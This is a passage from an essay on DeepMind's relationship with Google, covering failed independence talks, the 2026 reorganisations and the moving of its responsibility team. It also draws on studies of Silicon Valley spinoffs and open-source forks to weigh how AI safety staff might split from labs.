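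Even the full $5 billion might not have lasted long. DeepMind's published accounts for 2017 show revenue of £54 million and a loss of £302 million, which implies costs of about £356 million, or $460 million at that year's exchange rate. At that level of spending, $5 billion would have lasted almost eleven years. In 2019, revenue of £266 million and a loss of £477 million imply costs of about $950 million, which would have used up the money in little more than five years. Nearly all the revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so an independent DeepMind would have had to replace it or keep selling to Alphabet.

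The staff could not simply resign together and carry on elsewhere. Contracts for senior researchers often require months of notice and may temporarily bar them from joining a competitor or recruiting colleagues. English courts enforce such terms if they go no further than the employer reasonably needs. California courts do not enforce most non-compete clauses, so Anthropic's founders found it easier to leave OpenAI.

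Google would also have kept the intellectual property. Under English law, an employer normally owns the code and inventions that its staff produce in the course of their work. DeepMind's researchers could have taken their skills and general knowledge with them, but they would have had to rebuild their systems without copying anything confidential.

Alphabet had recently shown that it was willing to sue over trade secrets. In February 2017 Waymo, its self-driving car company, sued Uber, alleging that a former Waymo engineer had taken thousands of confidential files before founding a company that Uber bought. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million. Anyone thinking of funding a breakaway DeepMind had to consider that some of the money might go to lawyers and that a court might stop the research for months.

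### Pichai's counter-proposal

In 2017 Pichai offered to split DeepMind. The researchers working on general AI would become semi-independent, and the applied team, which turned research into products, would join Google.

This appears to be the closest a leading lab's parent has come to proposing a split between mission-minded researchers and commercial staff. Unlike in the usual idea of a safety spin-off, the commercial staff would have moved out, and the safety researchers would presumably have stayed with the people building the most advanced systems. A researcher who wanted two more months of testing would no longer have worked alongside colleagues with a product to launch. But she would still have depended on Google for money and computers, and it was unclear from the term "semi-independent" who could overrule her.

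Google would have received the people most useful to its existing products and kept its claim on the research, while DeepMind's researchers would have gained some protection from product deadlines. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the offer would have assigned measurable and unmeasurable work to different people, with one company still paying for both.

The offer also had a drawback for DeepMind's founders, because the applied team was an important reason for Google to care what DeepMind wanted. Without it, the research unit would have looked to Google's accountants like a loss of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Google could easily have reduced its independence the next time the unit needed more computing power.

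A more basic difficulty, which became clear only later, was that Google would come to need general AI research for its products. In 2017 general research and product development still looked fairly separate, since DeepMind's most famous system played the board game Go. By 2023, general models were the products. If Google had made DeepMind semi-independent, DeepMind would have been working on the technology Google needed most when ChatGPT appeared, and Google would have had a strong reason to take that independence back.

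DeepMind and Google never carried out the division Pichai had proposed, but some of the applied work moved to Google anyway. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its app for British hospitals would join Google's new health division. DeepMind also disbanded the panel of outside reviewers that had scrutinised its health work. Suleyman, who had led the applied side, moved to Google at the end of 2019. Google therefore got part of what the offer would have given it, but the researchers did not get the independence offered in return.

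In December 2019 Pichai, the best-placed opponent of a full spin-off, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. Alphabet would have to approve any spin-off. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. According to the Journal, DeepMind's leaders had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

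### Why a successful unit finds it hard to leave

As a unit's work becomes more valuable, its parent has more reason to keep it, and outsiders have more reason to pay for its departure. The outcome depends largely on whether the staff could really leave without the parent's permission.

Suppose a research unit is worth $10 billion to its parent if it stays. If the parent agrees to a spin-off, it keeps a stake and a licence to the research, together worth $7 billion. If it refuses and the staff walk out, it keeps the code and whoever remains, worth $4 billion. Refusing is therefore the better choice only if the chance of a walkout is below 50%. At 20%, refusing is worth $8.8 billion on average, but at 60% it is worth $6.4 billion, less than the spin-off.

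Suppose that a few years earlier each of these figures was a tenth as large, and that an independent lab needed $2 billion to start. Few outsiders would have put $2 billion into a unit worth $1 billion. A spin-off would have cost the parent only $300 million, but the parent had no reason to accept that loss because the staff had nowhere to go. Later the staff can find backers, but the parent would lose ten times as much by agreeing to a spin-off.

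The parent can also spend money to make a walkout less likely. If bonuses, computing power and promises of autonomy cut the chance from 60% to 20%, refusing would again be worth $8.8 billion. That is $1.8 billion more than the $7 billion spin-off, so the parent would pay up to that much for the reduction. An offer of semi-independence could work the same way, since it might persuade enough people to stay while the parent keeps ownership.

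Long negotiations may also help the parent company. DeepMind's researchers kept working for Google during the talks, and the hope of a deal gave them a reason to wait. Google could benefit from this without having planned it. The founders might have done better by setting a deadline, but it would have been convincing only if the new organisation's money and computers were ready. Microsoft had both when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023.

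A safety team would be in a weaker position than DeepMind was. If the team has nothing to sell, investors have little reason to fund it, however valuable its work is to the public, so it would depend mainly on donors. The parent could probably replace the team more cheaply than it could replace the people who train its models, unless the team's methods also made the models easier to sell.

### DeepMind becomes part of Google

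After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. The unit's research was to "help power the next generation of our products and services". Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain, became Google's chief scientist.

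Google DeepMind presented the merger as a way to speed up progress and develop more capable systems safely. Hassabis gained staff and influence inside Google. But his unit was now responsible for Google's flagship models, which made its departure much harder to imagine than in 2016.

Pichai brought DeepMind closer to Google again in June 2025. He appointed Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, to the new post of Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to The Star's *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

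On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice-president under Pichai, not as chief executive. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) reports that he oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Pichai had offered in 2017 to separate research from products, but now one manager who answers to him runs both.

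Some employees saw the lower title as a further loss of influence for a once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers made a similar complaint in Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

Google disputes this. It told Fortune that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy and separate leadership, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London. A few anonymous engineers cannot speak for thousands of colleagues, and a title by itself proves little. The new reporting line is better evidence because it determines who settles a dispute over a launch.

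Google also had commercial reasons to tighten its control. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed several release dates, and the engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize AI that writes code. "We have to accelerate all this work," Pichai wrote to staff. A parent is most likely to override a unit's independence when the unit falls behind, which is also when safety staff are most likely to need protection from a rushed launch.

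Google has also moved away from the 2014 promise about military use. In February 2025 it dropped the commitment in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, had argued against the deal inside the company for months and had tried to win Dean's support. He later resigned over it.

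The Pentagon deal finally led some of the London staff to seek a union in May. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides have disagreed about which staff the union should represent, though Google says it is negotiating in good faith. Unlike Project Mario, a union does not need $5 billion or Google's code. But its members would remain Google employees, and any gains would depend on an agreement with the company.

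#### The responsibility team

The reorganisation soon reached staff who check the models. In early September 2026, Google moved DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people into Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members feared they would lose touch with Gemini's developers and no longer know which questions to ask. They also worried about their independence. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, several asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

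Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models. Helen King of Google DeepMind also gave the team assurances about its access, computing power, headcount and freedom to publish outside the company, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

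Two years earlier, in 2024, Google had used a similar argument for the opposite move, transferring responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). As with OpenAI's safety teams, there are arguments for both arrangements. But if closeness to the builders mattered in 2024, Google needs to explain how the team will manage without it.

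Global Affairs is also an odd place to look for independence, because part of its job is to persuade governments that Google can be trusted. Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and she wants two more months to investigate. It helps that her new managers have no sales targets for the model, but they still have a reason to prefer a mild report, or no published report. An independent risk office, or a reporting line to the board's auditors, would give her the same distance from the builders without this conflict of interest.

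King's assurances cover the right issues, and outsiders could eventually check some of them. Publishing an unwelcome finding about Gemini under its new managers would be good evidence that the team had kept its freedom. A fall in its publications would be a bad sign, though not proof, because the researchers might have moved to more confidential work.

### The companies Google did let go

Alphabet has been much more willing to support other departures from DeepMind. In November 2021, about seven months after the talks on independence ended, it launched Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs using AI. Isomorphic built on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hassabis became its chief executive and kept the post when he stopped running DeepMind in 2026.

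Alphabet risked little by moving Isomorphic out of DeepMind. Isomorphic does not compete with Google for customers, because its revenue comes from research for drug companies such as Novartis and Eli Lilly. Google kept the Gemini models and the people needed to build them, and Isomorphic remained an Alphabet subsidiary. Isomorphic also raised $600 million from investors in 2025, which spared Alphabet some of the cost of a business that may take many years to produce an approved drug.

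Discovery Loop is a harder case, because Google lost some of its best AI researchers to it. On the day Hassabis stepped aside, Jeff Dean announced he was leaving to found the company with three colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, who had helped lead work on Gemini. Alphabet's shares fell 4%. Google still became a founding investor. It also supplies the company with cloud computing and plans to do joint research with it.

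Like Anthropic, Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation. Explaining why he wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, Dean told the New York Times that Discovery Loop might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). There is no public sign that he left over safety.

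By December the company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion, about $28 million per person. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the investment and Alphabet took part, as BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) reports. With that much outside money available, Google probably could not have kept the founders by refusing to cooperate. By investing, it kept a share of any profits, a customer for its cloud business and a connection to the research. This is like the choice between $7 billion and $4 billion in the earlier example, when the staff are almost certain to leave.

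| Proposal or company | What leaves DeepMind or Google | What Google or Alphabet keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Project Mario, 2016 | All of DeepMind | Three of nine board seats |
| Pichai's offer, 2017 | General AI research, partly | The applied team and a hold on the research |
| Isomorphic Labs, 2021 | AI for drug discovery | Control of the company |
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | Four senior researchers | A stake, a cloud contract and joint research |

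Google's reason for supporting Discovery Loop was not that its work was especially cautious. Discovery Loop plans to use automated experiments to improve its own machine-learning systems before applying them to fields such as chip design and biology, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026). The startup says it has already run more than 5,000 of these improvement loops. The July letter on pacing was about this general kind of research. If Discovery Loop succeeds, Google will have helped to fund another developer in the AI race.

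A safety unit with access to unreleased models and the right to publish its findings would have a power over Google that Isomorphic and Discovery Loop do not have. That could make Google reluctant to release it, even though the unit would not compete with Gemini and Google could keep a stake or a contract. Google would probably agree most readily to a unit without those rights, so the staff would need to secure both before leaving, while Google still depended on them.

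## How earlier splits in technology firms and software projects turned out

Jeff Dean left Google with Alphabet as an investor in his new company, whereas most people who leave a technology firm to start a similar one keep no link with their old employer. In the most famous example, eight employees resigned in 1957 from Shockley Laboratories, the first semiconductor firm in what became Silicon Valley, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor.

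### Fairchild and the firms its staff founded

William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor, chose his staff well but managed them badly. He also gave up on silicon transistors and turned to a device of his own that was hard to manufacture. The eight employees who left to found Fairchild wanted to keep working on silicon transistors. Klepper (2007) reports in *Silicon Valley* that Fairchild had 5% of the market by 1960 and 13% by 1966, while Shockley's firm never succeeded.

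Fairchild soon began losing its own staff too. In 1961 two groups left to found Amelco and Signetics because they thought Fairchild was too slow to develop integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip. The founders of Intel left in 1968 and those of AMD in 1969.

Klepper traced 91 chip makers whose founders had come from other chip makers. Fairchild's staff founded 24 of them by 1986, and the staff of three of those 24 (National, Intel and Signetics) founded another 20. By the definition used here, the 1957 split was far from stable. Shockley's critics got the silicon transistors they wanted, but disputes over technology and management kept dividing Fairchild, the firm they had founded.

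#### How often disagreement was the cause

Klepper, one of the two economists who developed the disagreement model of walkouts, studied the origins of 13 leading Silicon Valley chip makers. For 12 of them, he lists a disagreement about strategy, a conflict with management or both. The exception is Zilog, whose founders left Intel because of "personal tensions".

Only five of the 12 cases involved a disagreement about strategy, always over which technology to develop. Nine involved a conflict with management, often after outsiders had taken charge. Five of these arose at firms whose owners came from another industry, and AMD's founders left after Fairchild's parent company hired a chief executive from Motorola. Some of the conflicts were partly about money. For example, the chemical company Union Carbide refused stock options to the head of its semiconductor business, who left and founded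 Intersil.

*Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) found similar reasons in the car and laser industries. Disagreements with the parent firm led to the founding of nine of 13 leading American car makers started by people from the industry. In five of eight laser spinoffs, the founders left to develop a technology they had worked on but their employer had decided not to pursue. Three of the eight licensed technology from their old employer, so some of these departures were friendlier than Fairchild's.

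These counts cover firms that did well or that seemed typical to the researchers. A founder whose firm failed in its second year may have left for different reasons, but nobody wrote a history of that firm. Successful founders also have a reason to remember leaving over a good idea that their boss failed to recognize. The evidence shows that disagreement often led to important new firms. It doesn't show how often disagreement leads people to leave, because it omits everyone who lost an argument and stayed.

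#### How the new firms fared

Of the 79 new firms that came out of Silicon Valley chip makers, 43 grew large enough to appear in an industry list of the bigger producers. A founder's previous employer seems to have mattered. Of the 73 firms whose founders came from a top-20 producer, 19 (26%) reached the top 20 themselves, compared with two of the other 18 (11%). Both of those two had founders who had worked for a top-20 producer earlier in their careers. The second group is so small that the gap could be due to chance.

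Car makers followed much the same pattern. Klepper (2009) studied 725 American car makers in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* and found that better firms produced more new firms, which in turn did better than other new firms. Klepper used this to explain why the industry gathered around Detroit, but Pillai later re-examined that explanation in *Scaling Production* because of two anomalies. Laser start-ups founded by people from the laser industry survived much longer than other laser start-ups.

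Anthropic's success therefore fits a long pattern, since its founders came from a leading lab. The same pattern gives less reason to expect a new lab to stay together. Each year, chip makers in their first five years produced about one new firm for every 25 of them. Those aged 16 to 20 produced about one for every six, and the rate fell after that. Anthropic is in its sixth year and still has all seven founders, but if labs resemble chip makers, the years when it is most likely to split could still be ahead.

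Founders who left one company do not necessarily become more tolerant of people leaving their own. Intel's founders had seen what departures did to Fairchild, so they tried to discourage employees from leaving by threatening to sue over trade secrets, whether or not any had been taken. Intel's staff still founded six new firms by 1986.

### What a walkout does to the old company

Fairchild's market share fell from 13% in 1966 to 9% in 1975 and 5% in 1985. In 1987, National, which Fairchild's former head of manufacturing had built up, bought what was left. Klepper writes that the loss of so many employees weakened Fairchild, but its owners also knew little about semiconductors. Bad management can both drive people out and damage the company, so anyone who compares a firm before and after a walkout may blame the people who left for harm that their managers did.

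One way to reduce this problem is to compare departures with each other. In *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?*, Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2012) studied departures from legal services firms, using US Census Bureau records that link employees to their employers. They could see whether each person who left joined an established competitor or founded a new firm, and how the old firm did afterwards. They used earnings to estimate each employee's value.

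High earners were less likely to leave than their colleagues, but those who left were more likely to found a firm than to join one. In the working-paper version, Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2009) report that founders also harmed their old firm more than people who joined a competitor, even when the two groups were similar in observable quality. The researchers suggest that people who leave take business opportunities with them, along with their skills and useful assets.

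If this holds for AI labs, OpenAI lost more when Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic than it would have if he had joined DeepMind. But the comparison doesn't account for qualities that earnings don't reflect, such as the ability to persuade colleagues to leave too. Lawyers may also take their clients with them, whereas safety researchers usually have none. Klepper and Thompson summarise an earlier study of Silicon Valley law firms, which found that firms whose lawyers had left to start a new one were more likely to fail than comparable firms.

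McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee (2009), in *A Good Riddance?*, are more positive about such departures. They studied how departures from hard disk drive makers affected the parent company's technology, rather than its sales or survival. They accept that the parent loses important staff and that its routines suffer, but they think people overstate the damage. Over time a company becomes resistant to change while its market moves on, and departures can force it to catch up.

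Klepper and Thompson report that 26% of the 153 firms that started making disk drives between 1977 and 1997 had founders from the industry. A firm from this group was the first to sell each of the five major new designs that made drives smaller. In several cases, the engineers' old company had built a working prototype, then dropped it because its existing customers showed little interest. The engineers left in frustration and built the drive elsewhere.

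A walkout can also help the parent by ending an argument. Suppose 100 researchers spend 15% of their time arguing about strategy, which leaves the equivalent of 85 people doing research. If ten dissenters leave and the arguments stop, the remaining 90 get more done than the 100 did. When the argument was about disk drives, this was good for the company and probably for its customers. But if the ten wanted two more months of testing before each launch, the lab now builds models faster and tests them less, which would count as an improvement in a study of technological performance.

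Fairchild also partly supports Amodei's claim that a successful new company can change the old one. After Amelco and Signetics showed that integrated circuits would sell, Fairchild put much more effort into them and won about 30% of the market, because it found a competitor's success more convincing than an employee's argument. Fairchild could see that customers wanted integrated circuits, but an AI lab may never learn which disaster a competitor's extra testing prevented.

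### Separate units under one leadership

A company can also give new work its own unit but have it share senior managers with the rest of the business. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) compared this arrangement with three others, using 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted an attempt as successful if the product did well commercially or the company applied what it had learned.

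| How the company organised the work | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Within its ordinary departments | 7 | 25% |
| In a team drawn from several departments | 9 | 0% |
| In an independent unit outside the management hierarchy | 4 | 0% |
| In a separate unit whose head belonged to the senior management | 15 | Over 90% |

The 25% is presumably approximate, since a quarter of seven is not a whole number. The existing business also held steady or improved in nearly every case that used a separate unit with shared management, but it often declined under the other structures.

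Eight companies moved to a separate unit with shared management partway through a project, and seven of those projects then did much better. Three companies moved away from that structure, and two of their projects then did much worse.

The newspaper *USA Today* completely separated its online news service from the paper, and the arrangement failed. In 1995 the publisher, Tom Curley, let Lorraine Cichowski set up the service on a different floor with staff from outside the paper. Cichowski was on Curley's executive team, but its other members saw the website as a competitor and had no reason to share money or reporters with it. The website ran short of cash and began to lose talented people. Cichowski asked to spin it out entirely, but Curley refused and replaced her in 2000.

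He kept the website separate from the newspaper, with its own staff and culture, but had the heads of both meet daily to plan their coverage. He also gave executives a common bonus for growth across the newspaper, the website and television, and dismissed those who did not support the plan. He removed 40% of his executive team in all. The paper made $60 million during the internet crash, when other newspapers' profits collapsed.

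The contrast between 0% and over 90% comes from a small sample. If independent units succeeded 30% of the time, all four would fail by chance about 24% of the time. O'Reilly and Tushman also did not assign structures at random. A company that gives a project its own unit and a seat among the senior managers has probably decided that the project matters, and may give it more money and better people. Companies tend to reorganise projects that are going badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. At *USA Today* the structure, the leader and the bonuses all changed at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

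However, when the new product was meant to replace an existing one, ordinary departments did as well as separate units with shared management. AI labs are often in this position, since each new model replaces the last.

The study is still useful for thinking about a safety team, because Cichowski, like teams at OpenAI and Google, needed something that other managers controlled. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did not get the computing power it had been promised, and Google's responsibility team feared losing touch with the people who build Gemini. A seat among the senior managers would help a safety team get what it needs from other managers.

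Curley's bonus for growth, however, would give anyone who checks models a reason to approve every launch. And unlike a website, which succeeds by attracting readers, a safety team sometimes succeeds by stopping a product. O'Reilly and Tushman studied no unit with that job.

### When software projects fork

Free software licences let anyone copy and change the code, so developers who disagree with a project's leaders can start a separate version under another name, called a fork. They start with everything from the original project except its name and the colleagues who stay, whereas DeepMind's founders would have had to leave Google's code behind.

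In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) tried to find every significant fork. They went through 1,500 Wikipedia pages and identified 220. They counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, a copy of the code, its own website and other infrastructure, and a separate group of developers.

The most common reason for forking was technical, such as a feature that the original developers would not accept (27%). In 20% of cases, the original project had stopped or seemed likely to. Another 13% of forks began because developers wanted the community to have more say, 11% because of legal issues such as licences, 9% because of a company's commercial strategy and 7% because of more fundamental differences among the developers. Another 2% were experiments, often with the original project's approval. The researchers found no reason for 10%.

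The researchers had trouble telling some of the reasons for forking apart. One group forked the messaging program Pidgin because its developers would not let users resize the text box. That counts as a technical reason, but the dispute was about more than the box. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) also lists disputes over governance among the motives for forking.

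To see what happens after a disagreement, it helps to leave out the 44 forks that began because the original was ending:

| Outcome | All forks | Without those 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 (44%) | 95 (55%) |
| Only the fork continued | 65 (30%) | 21 (12%) |
| Only the original continued | 30 (14%) | 30 (17%) |
| Neither continued | 19 (9%) | 19 (11%) |
| The two merged again | 7 (3%) | 7 (4%) |
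| Other | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

More than half of these splits left two working projects, and very few ended in a merger. When projects did merge, one side often gave up its code. When the developers of the GCC compiler reunited with those of a fork called EGCS, they replaced the original code with the fork's, which was technically better.

The figures probably make forks look more durable than they are. A fork that collapsed within a month was unlikely to be mentioned on Wikipedia. The researchers checked five to eight forks an hour and counted a project as active if they found any activity since mid-2010, so a fork listed as "continued" may have had only one volunteer fixing an occasional bug. Many of the forks were also only a few years old.

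Repeated forks in some software projects support the worry about fragmentation. The database MySQL, for example, has forked several times, and Robles and González-Barahona thought that after a first fork, people needed less reason to start another. People who have seen one group leave and survive know that it is possible.

#### LibreOffice and io.js

LibreOffice is one of the best-known forks that stayed separate. It split from OpenOffice.org, a free rival to Microsoft Office whose development Sun Microsystems controlled until Oracle bought Sun in early 2010. Many contributors did not trust Oracle to look after the project, and that September a group of them launched LibreOffice under a new foundation. They invited Oracle to join the foundation and donate the OpenOffice.org name, but Oracle kept the name and asked the foundation's members to leave the old project's council.

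Oracle gave up on OpenOffice the following year and handed it to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many free software projects. The two projects stayed separate, even though the contributors' main complaint had been about Oracle. LibreOffice now had its own foundation, name and users, and the two foundations preferred different licences. LibreOffice could use Apache's code, but Apache's rules kept OpenOffice from taking most of LibreOffice's. Most of the active developers stayed with LibreOffice, which went on adding features. OpenOffice had little more than maintenance releases in the decade after 2014.

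The developers who split io.js from Node.js later rejoined the original project. Node.js lets programmers run JavaScript on servers, and in 2014 the company Joyent owned its trademark and had the final say over it. Several leading contributors thought that Joyent released new versions too slowly and gave them too little influence. Late that year they forked the project as io.js and put it under a technical committee that made its decisions in the open. They published their first release in January 2015.

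In February Joyent announced plans to hand Node.js to an independent foundation. The io.js committee voted in May to join it, and in September the combined project released Node.js 4.0, which used much of the io.js code. The project also adopted much of io.js's way of making decisions.

Joyent's control of Node.js had caused the fork, and Joyent made the reunion possible by handing that control to a body in which the dissenters had a large share of the power. Oracle also gave up control, but to an organisation that had its own rules and did not include the people who had left. It also helped that the io.js developers had been gone for only a few months, so the two versions of the code were still close. Both versions used the same licence, and almost everyone who used Node.js relied on the same library of add-on packages, so the companies that depended on Node.js had good reason to want a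 single version.

OpenAI and Anthropic have few of these advantages. They have built separate models for almost six years, and each has its own investors and customers. Amodei reportedly turned down a merger in 2023, and competition regulators would now probably object to one. If a lab wants its safety staff to come back, the example of io.js suggests it should offer them real authority within months, before they have built much of their own.

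### How far the lessons apply to AI labs

The studies measure whether firms and projects survived, how much they sold and how good their technology was, but not whether a split made a product safer. Fairchild's eight founders were right about silicon, and their success proved it within a few years. But safety staff who leave a lab because they think it tests too little could be right even if no disaster ever happens, and they could build a very successful company even if they are wrong.

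Starting an AI lab also costs far more than starting a chip company did. AMD's founders started with about $100,000 in 1969. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first year, more than a hundred times as much after inflation, and later needed tens of billions. In the disagreement model, high costs mean fewer walkouts, but they also make founders more dependent on whoever can fund them. Many of the chip makers raised money from customers and from investors who had worked in the industry. A new AI lab may have to take money from a chip supplier or a cloud company that profits when the lab trains larger models.

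Software forks and AI labs differ most in who suffers from a failure. Robles and González-Barahona concluded that forking helps software to last, because users need only one of the two projects to survive. If each independently has a 90% chance of surviving, there is a 99% chance that at least one does. But a single AI lab could cause a catastrophe for everyone, so, as in the unilateralist's curse, another lab adds to the danger unless its example makes the others more careful.

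The software fork OpenBSD comes closer than most to showing how that could happen. Theo de Raadt founded it in 1995 after the other leaders of NetBSD, a free operating system, forced him out. The quarrel was largely personal, and Robles and González-Barahona classify the fork under differences among the developers. But OpenBSD's developers soon made security their main aim and combed the code for flaws. In 1999 they released OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to other computers securely. Most versions of Linux now include it, as do Apple's and Microsoft's operating systems.

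Through OpenSSH, OpenBSD improved the security of much larger competitors without winning many of their users. OpenSSH spread because it was free, solved a problem the competitors also had, and did not require them to slow down. A safety method published by a small lab might spread in the same way, but getting other labs to adopt a promise to delay a launch would be much harder. OpenBSD's influence did not bring in much money. In 2014, with OpenSSH running on servers all over the world, the project had to ask for donations to pay its electricity bill.
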